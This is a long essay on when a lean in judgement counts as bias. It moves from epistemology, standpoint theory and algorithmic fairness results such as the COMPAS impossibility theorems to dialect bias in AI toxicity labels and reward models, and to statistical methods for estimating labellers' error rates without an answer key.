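Another of McDowell's claims is hard to reconcile with openness to correction. He thinks that, for a virtuous person, some considerations are "silenced", meaning that they don't count as reasons at all, rather than being outweighed. When courage requires a soldier to stay, he doesn't see the danger as any reason to run. But a fanatic also sees no reasons on the other side. If Ruth doesn't see the price of eggs as a reason at all, she may be seeing the case clearly, or she may have forgotten that some families can barely afford food. McDowell does allow that seeing a case properly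 can take effort, and that argument can help. So Ruth can stop treating a consideration as a reason once she has understood it, but if she never thought about it, her failure to see it as a reason is no evidence that it isn't one.

### Can a biased believer know?

Kelly argues that biased people can sometimes know something even when their bias guarantees that they would have believed it had it been false. His claim conflicts with the sensitivity condition on knowledge, which Robert Nozick proposed in 1981. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge* explains, Nozick thought that someone knows a claim only if she wouldn't have believed it, using the same method, had it been false. A woman who sees a tree in her garden satisfies this condition, because she wouldn't believe there was a tree there if there weren't one.

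Sosa proposed a different condition, safety. *Beware of Safety* quotes his definition, on which a belief is safe if the person would not have held it without its being true. A belief can be safe without being sensitive, although safety sounds like sensitivity in reverse. We test for sensitivity by imagining the smallest change to the world that would make the belief false, however large that is, and asking whether the person would still hold it. For safety, we consider only situations much like the actual one and ask whether the person might have held the belief falsely in any of them. Suppose someone believes that no demon is feeding her false experiences. If a demon were doing so, she would still believe that none was, so her belief isn't sensitive. But it is safe if such demons are a very remote possibility.

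In Kelly's main cases, as described in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, three people believe that pit bulls are dangerous, which is true in his example. The unbiased thinker believes it only because she has compelling evidence. The biased thinker believes it without any evidence. The intermediate thinker has no evidence either, but was born with the belief. The reviewer suggests imagining snakes instead of pit bulls, since evolution may well have favoured people who feared snakes without waiting for evidence. Kelly thinks the intermediate thinker can have knowledge, because it is no accident that he is right.

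Only the unbiased thinker's belief is sensitive. The other two would still believe that pit bulls were dangerous even if the breed were harmless. Their beliefs may still be safe, if it would have taken a great deal to make pit bulls harmless. But then the biased thinker's belief is as safe as the intermediate thinker's, so safety in this simple form can't explain why only one of them knows. The origin of the belief also matters. The biased thinker could easily have become prejudiced against a harmless breed instead, whereas natural selection would be less likely to produce an inborn fear of something harmless.

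Both conditions are poor tests of basic moral beliefs. Many philosophers think that if a hen's suffering matters, it couldn't have failed to matter. In that case the belief isn't false in any possible situation, so even someone who adopted it by tossing a coin would pass both tests. The tests are more informative about single pairs of answers, because which answer is better depends on ordinary facts, such as what the user asked. When Sam correctly picks the higher-weight answer, he would have picked it even if it had been worse, whereas Ruth usually wouldn't have.

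The reviewer answers Kelly with Truenorth, the man who always points north when blindfolded but has no evidence that he can. In the full story, his ancestors evolved the inner compass because it helped them find water and avoid swamps, and people stopped relying on it once they could make better compasses. Truenorth's ability is therefore no more accidental than the intermediate thinker's belief. The reviewer thinks Truenorth still obviously doesn't know which way is north, because from his own point of view he is only guessing.

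A reliable lean might count as knowledge even when the person has no evidence that it is reliable. Most of us would say that a homing pigeon knows its way home, though it has no evidence about its sense of direction. Sosa distinguished "animal knowledge", which requires only a reliable ability, from "reflective knowledge", which also requires some perspective on what one knows. Truenorth could have the first without the second. That would explain why he seems to know something when we look at his record, and why he would be foolish to risk a lot on it.

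Hughes's *Evidence and Bias* raises a problem for the principle behind the reviewer's objection. Hughes imagines Blixa, a man whose beliefs are irrational because of biases he can't detect by introspection. If such a man is possible, people can't always tell by introspection which of their beliefs are rational. But this shows only that a hidden bad influence can make a belief irrational, not that a hidden good influence, which is all Truenorth has, is enough to justify one.

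Another objection concerns people who learn they are biased. Michael Veber argues in *Biased Knowers, Biased Reasons, and Biased Philosophers* (2024) that Kelly hasn't shown that we can know something on the basis of reasons we know to be biased. Veber is discussing scepticism about the external world, but the worry also applies to Ruth. If she learned that her sympathy for hens came mainly from a charity's advertisements, she would need some reason to think the advertisements were accurate before she could keep relying on it.

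Kelly's intermediate thinker is also a poor model for values. Snakes were dangerous to our ancestors, and that danger explains why people might be born fearing them. If we are born with compassion, the likely explanation is that caring for children and allies helped our ancestors leave descendants. That explanation would be just as good if a hen's suffering didn't matter. So even if Kelly is right about pit bulls, an inborn lean towards compassion needs some other support.

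### Do people have intellectual virtues?

Some philosophers doubt that many people have the stable abilities Ruth would need. Mark Alfano, in *Expanding The Situationist Challenge To Responsibilist Virtue Epistemology* (2012), argues that three claims can't all be true: that many people know quite a lot, that knowledge requires the responsibilists' virtues, and that most people lack those virtues. He thinks we should keep the first claim. In support of the third, he cites experiments in which trivial things, such as a change of mood or whether everyone else in the room agreed, affected what people believed. Alfano's *Expanding the situationist challenge to reliabilism about inference* (2014) makes a parallel argument against reliabilists, based on research suggesting that people draw most of their conclusions using mental shortcuts.

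After other researchers failed to reproduce some of the experiments, Alfano recommended suspending judgement about his argument against responsibilists, though he stood by the one against reliabilists. John Turri replies that knowledge doesn't require reliability. In his experiments, about 80% of people said that someone who saw or remembered something correctly knew it, whether that person was usually right or usually wrong. Turri's reply may answer the challenge to our everyday talk about knowledge, but it doesn't help the company, which needs most of its labels to be correct.

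Samuelson and Church (2015), in *When Cognition Turns Vicious*, argue that a fast, automatic judgement is not a vice in itself, even when it is wrong. The vice is failing to check it with slower, deliberate thinking when it needs checking. They call it intellectual arrogance to rely too much on one's own perspective, and intellectual diffidence to give in too easily to other people's. The corresponding virtue is intellectual humility. On their view, Ruth's immediate sympathy for the chicks is fine so long as she notices when a pair needs more thought. She would be diffident if she dropped a sound judgement merely because her colleagues disagreed.

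Samuelson and Church cite evidence that some people are better at this than others. In one study, 349 students gave their opinions on social and political issues and later rated the quality of a fictitious person's arguments about the same issues. Some students' ratings depended mostly on the quality of the arguments, and others' on whether they already agreed. Students who rated by quality scored higher on a measure of open-minded thinking, even after the researchers controlled for cognitive ability. This is some evidence for a stable trait, although rating an argument well is easier than judging how much a hen's suffering matters.

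Checking one's judgement can also go wrong. In another study, people who knew how a war had ended tried to think of reasons it might have ended differently. Those asked for twelve reasons were more likely to think the outcome had been predictable all along than those asked for two, perhaps because running out of reasons made the alternatives seem unlikely. If the company wants Ruth to consider the other side, it should probably ask her for a couple of points in favour of the answer she rejected, not a long list. Hughes adds that people who try to correct their own biases often correct too little or too much, and that any improvement is usually temporary.

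In *Cognitive bias, situationism, and virtue reliabilism*, Bland (2021) argues that the research makes people look worse than they are because it mostly tests them alone. People reason much better when they can criticise one another. In the psychologist Philip Tetlock's forecasting tournament, teams were on average 23% more accurate than individuals after a year. But forecasters eventually learn what happened, whereas labellers who discussed their pairs would learn only about facts they had missed. Discussion would also do little for a panel whose members all leaned the same way from the start, since none of them would have a reason to object.

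### Does social position help people to see?

Standpoint theorists argue that some people can see certain wrongs better because of their position in society. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Standpoint Theory* traces the idea to Hegel and Marx, whose followers held that workers were better placed than owners to understand capitalism. Feminists later made a similar claim about people at the margins of society, who may have a "double vision". A domestic servant, for example, has to understand her employers' view of the household as well as her own, while her employers can get by without understanding hers.

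Many standpoint theorists hold that people have to achieve a standpoint by reflecting together on what has happened to them, and some think that outsiders can achieve it too. Standpoint theorists don't generally claim that oppression automatically makes people wiser. The advantage they describe is also limited to understanding how the oppression in question works. In Sosa's terms, it is a competence in one field of questions, so the theory doesn't imply that a servant's position improves her knowledge of chemistry.

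Dror (2022), in *Is there an epistemic advantage to being oppressed?*, contrasts two possible explanations of such an advantage. Oppressed people may tend to have more relevant experience and more reason to pay attention, in which case others could learn the same things with effort. Or the advantage may come from living through oppression, so that nobody else can fully share it. Walter and Mossner (2026), in *Standpoint Epistemology and the Value of Emotions*, ask whether there is also an emotional advantage. If there is, a lean like Ruth's could come partly from having learned which situations deserve anger or pity.

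The strongest objection is that social position affects what people notice but doesn't consistently favour the oppressed. *Being marginalized doesn't make you smarter* (2026) makes this objection, arguing that oppression can also make someone's view less accurate, for instance by depriving her of a scientific education. It also gives the example of Friedrich Engels, a member of the bourgeoisie. Even if Marx's theory was largely correct, Engels seems to have understood capitalism better than most workers did.

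Standpoint theorists can accept the example of Engels, since they hold that outsiders can achieve a standpoint. But the more they insist that a standpoint is an achievement, the less we can infer from someone's social position alone. Suppose two women who have worked in the same factory disagree about whether its managers treat them unjustly. We can't settle which of them is right from their shared position, and if we say that only the one who sees injustice has achieved the standpoint, we have already assumed that she is right. We can still make the more modest claim that people who have been through something often notice facts that others miss, and we can check many of those facts.

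For farm animals, the company can use only the modest claim, that the advantage comes from experience and attention. If it came only from living through confinement, the hens would have it and no labeller could. Someone who has worked in a hen house may know things that Ruth doesn't, such as how birds behave when the cages are crowded. He may also have stopped noticing their distress years ago, or depend on the industry for his wages. The company would have good reason to ask him what he saw, but less reason to assume that his lean is the right size.

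## Can an accurate lean still be unfair?

A lean can be accurate and still unfair, because fairness depends not only on how often judgements are right but also on who bears the mistakes and how the facts came to be lopsided.

Suppose a court uses a test to predict which defendants will reoffend. The test flags 80% of those who will and wrongly flags 20% of those who won't. These rates are the same in two groups of 1,000 people, but half of the first group will reoffend, compared with a fifth of the second.

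| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| People who will reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Correct flags | 400 | 160 |
| Wrong flags | 100 | 160 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 80% | 50% |

The test classifies 80% of the people in each group correctly. It flags more people in the first group because more of them will reoffend, so its lean tracks the truth. Yet a flag is much weaker evidence against someone in the second group. If a judge jailed everyone the test flagged, half the people he jailed from that group would not have reoffended.

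The court could try to make flags equally reliable. If the test still caught 160 reoffenders in the second group, the court would have to reduce the wrong flags there from 160 to 40. A flag would then be correct 80% of the time in both groups. But the test would wrongly flag 20% of the first group's non-reoffenders and only 5% of the second group's, so people in the first group could complain instead.

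### The impossibility results

A dispute of this kind arose in 2016 over COMPAS, a program that courts across the United States use to score defendants' risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS had rated black defendants who didn't reoffend as high risk nearly twice as often as white defendants who didn't. The company that developed COMPAS replied that a high-risk rating was about equally reliable for both groups.

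Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, shows how both findings can be true. If $p$ is a group's base rate and $v$ is the share of flags that are correct, then

$$\text{wrong-flag rate} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-v}{v} \times \text{catch rate}$$

where the wrong-flag rate is the share of non-reoffenders flagged and the catch rate is the share of reoffenders flagged. If $v$ is the same in two groups but $p$ differs, the other two rates can't both be the same. In Chouldechova's data from Broward County, Florida, the base rates were 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants. She calculates that equalising the wrong-flag rates, while keeping flags equally reliable, would have meant missing about 70% of the black defendants who reoffended.

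The conflict disappears if the base rates are equal or the test is perfect. The equation shows that it can also disappear if the test never flags anyone wrongly, even if it misses some reoffenders. The wrong-flag rate is then zero in every group, and the test can miss the same share of reoffenders in each.

*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a similar result for scores that express probabilities. Its three conditions are that the scores are calibrated within each group, that people who will reoffend have the same average score in each group, and that people who won't reoffend do too. All three can hold at once only if the groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect.

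A short argument shows why. Call the average score of a group's reoffenders $a$ and the average score of its non-reoffenders $b$. Calibration makes the group's overall average score equal its base rate, so $p = pa + (1-p)b$, which rearranges to

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{b}{1-a}$$

If $a$ and $b$ are the same in both groups, $p$ must be too, unless $a$ is 1 and $b$ is 0, which is perfect prediction. Requiring only approximate fairness doesn't help much, because Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that the three conditions can nearly hold only when the base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. The theorem applies to human judges as well as to programs.

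Neither result shows which condition fairness requires, and both assume that the recorded outcomes are correct. Chouldechova warns that the records may be skewed because the police never identify many offenders. Suppose 60% of both groups reoffended, but the police caught five in six reoffenders from the first group and one in three from the second. The recorded rates would be 50% and 20%. A test that matched those records perfectly would predict who gets caught, but it would miss one in six reoffenders in the first group and two in three in the second.

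### Does fairness require calibration?

If the conditions conflict, perhaps some of them are not requirements of fairness. Brian Hedden argues for this in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021). He imagines giving each person a coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads, then sending people at random to one of two rooms. A program reports the number on each label as that person's score and predicts heads if it is above 50%.

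| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 at 75%, 8 at 12.5% | 10 at 60%, 10 at 40% |
| Coins that land heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Tails wrongly predicted as heads | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Heads wrongly predicted as tails | 1 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Heads predictions that are correct | 75% | 60% |

The program makes more mistakes in room B because the coins there are closer to even. No other method could be expected to do better, and the program treats nobody differently because of their room. Yet even with equal base rates, it violates ten of the eleven statistical criteria that Hedden considers. It satisfies only calibration within groups. He doesn't think calibration is enough for fairness, and he accepts that unequal error rates may be evidence of unfairness.

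Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022), in *People are not coins*, object that a coin's chance of landing heads is a property of that coin. A court can't release the same defendant a thousand times to see how often he reoffends, so it relies on what similar people did. They argue that judging someone by other people's behaviour conflicts with his claim to be treated as an individual, and that fairness may therefore also require, for example, equal error rates.

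Hedden has a partial answer, because he also describes a version in which people are sorted at random into two rooms and the predictions are ordinary ones about loans or crime. The error rates may again differ between the rooms, and again nobody suffers because of their room. His examples seem to show that unequal error rates aren't unfair in themselves, but not that they are harmless when the groups are races and a mistake can mean jail.

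Defenders of calibration often say that it makes a score mean the same thing for everyone. Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, replies that each person belongs to many groups. Suppose 100 women have a score of 60% and 60 of them reoffend, as do 60 of 100 men with that score. Among the women, 40 of the 50 who are under 25 might reoffend, but only 20 of the 50 who are older. The score is then calibrated for both women and men, but it understates the risk for young women and overstates it for older ones. Calibration within every possible group would require perfect prediction, because we could always define a group made up of the people the program gets wrong.

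In *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, Lippert-Rasmussen doubts that fairness requires even calibration, because in ordinary settings such as hiring we don't think a lack of it entails unfair bias. If he is right, none of the eleven criteria is a general requirement of fairness, though any of them might matter in a particular case.

### The proxy problem

The statistical criteria compare predictions with outcomes, so they can't show whether the outcomes result from an injustice. Johnson illustrates this by adding a fourth evaluator to her admissions example. Dr. R judges applicants only by their standardised test scores and avoids learning their gender. Mary has scored badly, so Dr. R rejects her.

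Johnson argues that this could still be gender bias. Women might score lower because they have less access to test preparation, which would also explain why Dr. R's rule tends to exclude them. The scores would then be a proxy for gender, even though Dr. R never sees anyone's gender. Johnson calls this the proxy problem.

Whether the rule is also inaccurate depends on what the missing preparation would have taught. Suppose coaching adds ten points to a score, and Mary, who had none, falls five points short. If coaching teaches only exam technique, she would do as well on the course as a coached applicant who scored ten points more, so the rule underrates her and is inaccurate as well as unfair. But if coaching teaches mathematics that students must already know for the course, Dr. R may be right that she would struggle. Records of past students would support the rule, because women among them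 would have struggled for the same reason.

Hedden points out that when a prediction leads to an unjust result, the fault may lie in society or in how people use the prediction. The university could keep Dr. R's forecast and offer Mary a preparatory course, which would help her more than an inflated forecast would. Hedden's point seems right about the forecast, but Dr. R also uses the scores to decide who gets in, and that decision carries Mary's disadvantage into the next stage of her life even if the forecast is correct.

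*Public justification and normatively meaningful bias* (2025) objects to a different step. It argues that the dominant accounts of algorithmic bias assume an egalitarian view of justice and that any action that helps to cause an unjust situation is itself wrong. Reasonable people dispute both assumptions, so the paper concludes that it is wrong to demand changes to an algorithm on that basis. Johnson could reply that her own account of bias is neutral, and that calling Dr. R's rule biased doesn't yet condemn it. But anyone who also calls the rule unfair needs a view about who should make up for unequal coaching.

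### Can a belief that fits the base rate wrong someone?

Some philosophers think a belief can wrong a person even if nobody acts on it. In 1995 the African American historian John Hope Franklin hosted a dinner at the Cosmos Club the night before he received the Presidential Medal of Freedom. A woman handed him her coat check and asked him to fetch her coat. Hedden credits Tamar Gendler with introducing the case to philosophers in 2011.

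Suppose nine in ten of the black men at the club that night worked there. Gendler argued that people who ignore base rates of this kind judge less accurately, because base rates are evidence. But using the base rate led the woman to insult her host.

She may simply have used it badly. If the staff wore uniforms and Franklin didn't, she had evidence about him in particular. Suppose staff were 50 times less likely than guests to be out of uniform. The odds that he worked there would fall from 9 to 0.18, a probability of about 15%. Her belief would then have been inaccurate as well as insulting, and using the evidence better would have prevented both faults.

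The dispute is about cases with no such evidence. If every man at the club wears the same dark suit, 90% is the right level of confidence. Defenders of moral encroachment, such as Rima Basu and Sarah Moss, hold that moral considerations can affect whether a belief is justified. On one version of this view, the woman needs more than 90% confidence before she may believe that Franklin is staff, because a mistake would wrong him.

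Critics reply that the harm of a mistake gives the woman a reason to act carefully but is not evidence of where the man works. She can remain 90% confident that he works there and still take her coat check to the desk. McKay and Efferson made the same point about beliefs when some errors do more harm than others.

This reply succeeds against anyone who wants the woman to lower her confidence to 50%, which would have the drawback Gendler describes. It works less well if believing something means treating the question as closed, because she can be 90% confident and still keep it open.

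A judge who uses base rates accurately may still be biased. In *Accuracy in social judgment does not exclude the potential for bias*, Freeman, Kerri Johnson and Stroessner argue from simulations and experiments that bias regularly accompanies probabilistically accurate judgements. For example, someone might be right about the share of black men who work at the club but still assume that Franklin works there after seeing his invitation.

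### Dialect and toxicity labels

To filter abusive messages, developers pay people to label examples as toxic or harmless, then train a model on the labels. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) recounts the early evidence that this process disadvantages people who write in African American English, a dialect with its own consistent grammar. In 2019, Sap and colleagues found that models trained on widely used data were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in the dialect. The same year, Davidson and colleagues found racial bias in models trained on each of five datasets. In 2022, Sap and colleagues reported that labellers with more racist beliefs were more likely to rate the dialect as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic.

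A higher rate of toxic labels for tweets in one dialect could be accurate if their content differed from that of other tweets. An experiment in the 2019 study by Sap and colleagues gave better evidence of bias. Labellers were less likely to call a tweet offensive when they knew its likely dialect. The words were the same, so knowing the dialect must have changed how the labellers read them.

More recent studies keep the meaning fixed and change the dialect. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, gave 19 language models 35 short texts, each written in both African American and standard English. Eighteen of the models labelled the African American version toxic more often, and the average gap across all 19 was nine percentage points. If toxicity depends on what a message conveys, the gap is an error and is unfair to people who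 write in African American English.

All 19 models were also less likely to call the African American version professional, by 77 points on average. It is harder to tell whether this lean is inaccurate. If "professional" means what most employers would accept, the models' answers might accurately reflect employers' prejudice. A company that used those answers to hire would have the same problem as Dr. R, because an accurate prediction of prejudice would help to continue it.

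The models disadvantaged Black applicants in some tests but not in others. When Törnberg changed only the name in a short biography, all 19 models favoured Black names when judging whether to hire someone, by three points on average. When he changed the dialect instead, all 19 leaned the other way, by 31 points. He suggests that developers may have corrected the bias that auditors can most easily see. Someone who tested only names could conclude that the models favour Black applicants.

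Preference labels may make the problem worse, because they come from comparisons. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had models rate the intelligence, politeness and other traits conveyed by 2,019 pairs of tweets, each pair with the same intended meaning in different dialects. The gap between dialects was larger when the models saw both tweets together than when they rated each alone. Training the models to give both versions the same score narrowed some gaps, but this didn't consistently carry over to side-by-side ratings.

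Researchers need a standard of correctness to tell whether a single label is wrong. Dorn, Chance and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger*, relied on African American annotators who were fluent in the dialect. By their standard, SpanEmo, a popular emotion-detection model, wrongly labelled as angry 25% of the non-angry tweets in general American English and 60% of those with many features of the dialect. An error this large could harm people if an employer or a mental health service relied on the model. But only three annotators set the standard for the dialect, and Dorn and colleagues call their labels "silver" because so few people can't represent a whole community.

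*ModelCitizens* (2025) reports that labellers from outside a group rated content targeting Black people as more toxic than Black labellers did, but rated content targeting Asians as less toxic than Asian labellers did. Adjusting all outsiders' ratings in the same direction would therefore help one group at the other's expense. Members of a group also disagree with each other, and *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) warns that comparing insiders with outsiders hides this. A company that wants to follow a community's judgement still has to decide how to treat minority views within that community.

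Reward models show a similar lean. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) used translation rules to put questions and pairs of answers into African American English. One answer in each pair was already marked as better. All 17 reward models they tested became less accurate at picking the better answer, by four percentage points on average. When a user asked for a partner's iPhone PIN, one model correctly preferred a refusal in the original wording but preferred an answer that gave a PIN when the question and answers were in dialect.

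Assuming translation didn't change which answers were better, this lean is inaccurate, and it is unfair because people who write in the dialect would get worse service. The evidence that reward models penalise the dialect itself is weaker. They scored the translated answers lower, but on human-written texts, slightly more models favoured the dialect than favoured mainstream English.

The reward models also preferred answers in mainstream English when the question was in dialect. This lean may be accurate if the better answer is the one users prefer. Mire and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Finch and colleagues in which speakers of the dialect rated a chatbot that used it as less trustworthy and less suited to its role than one that used mainstream English. If most speakers feel that way, the reward models may be favouring the answers they want. The lean could still be unfair to speakers who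 want replies in their own dialect, and the majority's preference may come from years of hearing that the dialect is inferior.

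## Can the labels alone show whether a lean is a bias?

The labels can't show whether a lean is a bias unless we add assumptions about the judges. The same labels can come from accurate judges, judges who lean too far or judges who lean too little. Statisticians can sometimes estimate how often judges err without an answer key, but these methods assume that the judges don't share mistakes. When most of a company's labellers lean one way, the company mainly needs to rule out a shared mistake.

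Call the higher-weight answer in each farm-animal pair A and the other answer B. The share of labels that go to A is

$$\text{share choosing A} = \pi h + (1-\pi) f$$

Here $\pi$ is the share of pairs in which A is truly better, $h$ is how often the labellers choose A when it is better, and $f$ is how often they choose A when B is better. The company knows that the left-hand side is 0.70, but it knows none of the three quantities on the right. All of these combinations give about 0.70:

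| $\pi$ | $h$ | $f$ | Pairs in which they wrongly chose A | Pairs in which they wrongly chose B | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Perfect tracking |
| 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 250 | 50 | A bias towards A |
| 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.13 | 20 | 170 | A lean towards A that is too weak |

More labels of the same kind would only let the company estimate the 0.70 share more precisely. Every other value of $\pi$ fits the labels too. If the labellers choose A 70% of the time whichever answer is better, they will choose A in about 700 pairs whether A is better in all 1,000 or in none.

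An answer key removes the difficulty. If the key showed that A was better in 500 pairs, and the labellers had chosen A in 450 of those and in 250 of the rest, the company could read off $h = 0.90$ and $f = 0.50$. For judgements on a numerical scale, the psychologists Tessa West and David Kenny published a fuller method in 2011, which they called the truth and bias model. In its simplest form,

$$J - \bar T = b + t\,(T - \bar T) + \text{error}$$

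where $J$ is a judge's score for a pair, $T$ is the true score and $\bar T$ is the average true score. The slope $t$ measures how closely the judgements follow the truth, and $b$ measures how far they lean in one direction overall. If the true scores average 2, the labellers' scores average 4, and a labeller's score rises by 0.8 for each extra point of true score, then $t$ is 0.8 and $b$ is 2. These labellers are good at telling strong cases from weak ones, and they still overrate A by two points on average. The full model can also include a suspected source of bias, such as the length of the answers, and estimate its pull separately from the pull of the truth. But every version needs $T$.

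### Estimating error rates without a key

One labeller's choices give the company a single share, but several labellers who judge the same pairs also give it a pattern of agreement. Suppose three labellers judge all 1,000 pairs, with the same $h$ and $f$ and with independent errors. Independence here means that once we know which answer is better, one labeller's choice tells us nothing more about another's. The three explanations then predict different votes:

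| Votes for A | Perfect tracking | Bias towards A | Lean too weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 700 | 427 | 436 |
| 2 | 0 | 309 | 333 |
| 1 | 0 | 201 | 127 |
| 0 | 300 | 63 | 104 |

In the second column, for example, all three labellers choose A in 0.9³ of the 500 pairs where A is better and in 0.5³ of the other 500, or about 427 pairs in total. Each labeller chooses A about 700 times in every column, but the company could still tell the columns apart by counting the votes for A on each pair.

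Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, used agreement in this way to assess medical tests. When two tests examine the same people, the results fall into four groups, two where the tests agree and two where they disagree. The four shares add up to one, so they give three independent numbers. The five unknowns are the share of people who are ill and two error rates for each test. A second population gives three more numbers. If the tests have the same error rates there, it adds only one unknown, the share of that population who are ill. The six numbers are then enough to solve for the six unknowns.

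Their example compared two skin tests for tuberculosis, using 555 people from a school district in the southern United States and 1,322 from a study at a Missouri sanatorium. They estimated that 2.7% of the first group and 71.7% of the second had the disease, and that the first test missed 3.4% of cases and the second 3.1%. They could check the estimated miss rates because the sanatorium study had also tried the tests on 362 patients whose tuberculosis had been confirmed by laboratory culture. Among those patients, the first test missed 3.0% and the second 3.3%.

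The method depends on four assumptions. The tests must err independently, they must have the same error rates in both populations, and the disease must be more common in one population than in the other. The tests must also do better than chance, because every solution has a mirror image in which the sick and the healthy are swapped. For the farm-animal pairs, the votes fit perfect tracking and its mirror image equally well, and in the mirror image A is better in only 300 pairs and the labellers pick the worse answer every time.

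Hui and Walter thought it reasonable to assume independence for tests with unrelated bases, such as an X-ray and a blood test. Their own two tests both looked for a reaction in the skin, so both might have missed a patient whose skin reacted weakly. The culture results suggest that this caused little error in their estimates of missed cases, but those results can't be used to check the estimates of false alarms.

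A company could imitate the design with one batch of serious questions about farming, where A is often better, and another about boiling eggs, where it seldom is. But this would work only if its labellers had the same error rates in both batches. Someone who can tell when an answer about slaughter should mention suffering might often get this wrong for recipes.

With three or more judges, labels from one population can be enough to estimate each judge's error rates. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) showed how to do this from patient records when nobody knows the patient's true condition. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes the procedure's two steps for use with AI judges.

 

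The procedure starts with a rough guess at each labeller's $h$ and $f$, perhaps based on how often she agrees with the majority. The first step uses those rates to calculate the probability that A is better in each pair. Suppose A and B are initially equally likely to be better, two mediocre labellers with $h = 0.6$ and $f = 0.4$ choose A, and a good one with $h = 0.9$ and $f = 0.1$ chooses B. The odds on A are $(0.6/0.4)^2 \times (0.1/0.9) = 0.25$, a probability of 20%, so the good labeller outweighs the other two. The second step counts this pair as one-fifth of a pair where A is better and four-fifths of a pair where B is better, does the same for every other pair using its own probability, and recalculates $\pi$ and each labeller's $h$ and $f$ from the totals. The two steps alternate until the estimates stop changing.

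This can reveal a labeller whose lean the others don't share. Someone who always chose A would end up with $h$ and $f$ both close to 1, so her votes would count for almost nothing. *PEBS* (2026) proposes a related correction for labellers who use the same rating scale differently. If one seldom gives more than 6 out of 10 and another often gives 9, pooling their ratings can make one answer look better than another just because the second labeller rated it.

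### When the judges share an error

Now suppose that A is better in only 500 pairs, but all three labellers like long answers and so choose A in the same 200 pairs where B is better. They will unanimously choose A in 700 pairs and B in 300. These counts match the perfect-tracking column of the table, so the method will estimate their error rate as zero.

Dawid and Skene's procedure searches for a hidden division of the pairs into two kinds that makes the labellers' errors independent within each kind. The two kinds could be "A is better" and "B is better", as we would like, but they could just as well be "A looks better to people who like long answers" and "B looks better to people who like long answers".

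A lean that only some judges share also causes errors. Torrance (1994) found in simulations that such methods underestimate the error rates of observers who make the same mistakes and overestimate those of independent observers in the same group. If nine labellers share a distortion and a tenth doesn't, the company may conclude that the tenth is the inaccurate one. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) gives an example with three AI judges, two of which share much of their training data. Even with the correct error rate for each judge, a method that assumes independence counts the pair's agreement as two separate pieces of evidence and picks the wrong label.

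Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, prove that without the assumption, when judges' errors may depend on one another in any way, the true share of pairs in which A is better could be anything from 0 to 1, however many judges vote. Their proof generalises the case in which the labellers choose A 70% of the time whichever answer is better. Any pattern of votes the company sees could be equally common among pairs where A is better and pairs where B is better. Assuming that judges are at least as likely to choose A when it is better as when B is better doesn't help, because they could still be equally likely to choose it in both cases.

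Majority votes have the same weakness. With 101 independent judges, each right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time. But if a shared lean, such as a habit of forgetting that fish may feel pain, leaves each judge right only 40% of the time on pairs about fish, the majority will be right on only about 2% of those pairs. This happens even if the judges never confer, and adding more judges makes it worse. Dawid and Skene's procedure wouldn't reveal the problem if the company ran it on the fish pairs alone. On the assumption that the judges do better than chance, it would return the mirror solution, in which each judge is right 60% of the time, and mislabel nearly every pair.

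AI judges share many errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine carried about as much information as 2.2 independent votes and did not meaningfully outperform its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Detecting these shared errors required known answers in both studies. On questions without known answers, the same panels would only have appeared to agree.

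A reward model trained on such labels will probably learn the shared error. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues this for shifts caused by labellers' condition when they labelled, and warns that more data alone may not remove them.

Labels can reveal some errors by contradicting each other. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found that inconsistency in two sets of labels leaned in a particular direction instead of averaging out. Removing the most inconsistent labellers reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. So a company can learn that part of its lean comes from people without settled views, but the remaining labellers could still be consistently wrong.

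### The surprisingly popular answer

Asking judges one extra question can sometimes reveal the right answer even when most of them are wrong. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, asked people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most said yes, probably because they knew it as a large, historic city in the state, but the capital is Harrisburg. The researchers also asked people to predict how others would vote, and chose the answer that got more votes than predicted, which was "no".

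Suppose 60% of people would say yes if Philadelphia were not the capital, and 90% would if it were. People who know these figures, but not which situation is real, will predict a yes vote between 60% and 90%. Because Philadelphia is not the capital, the actual yes vote is 60%, which is lower than predicted, so "no" is the surprisingly popular answer. In the real data, people who said yes expected nearly everyone to agree with them, while people who said no expected to be in the minority.

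Prelec and colleagues also show why asking people how confident they are isn't enough. They construct two questions. On both, two-thirds of people vote yes, the yes voters are 67% confident and the no voters are 83% confident. Everyone reasons perfectly from what they know, but the right answer is yes to one question and no to the other, so no rule that uses only votes and confidence can get both right.

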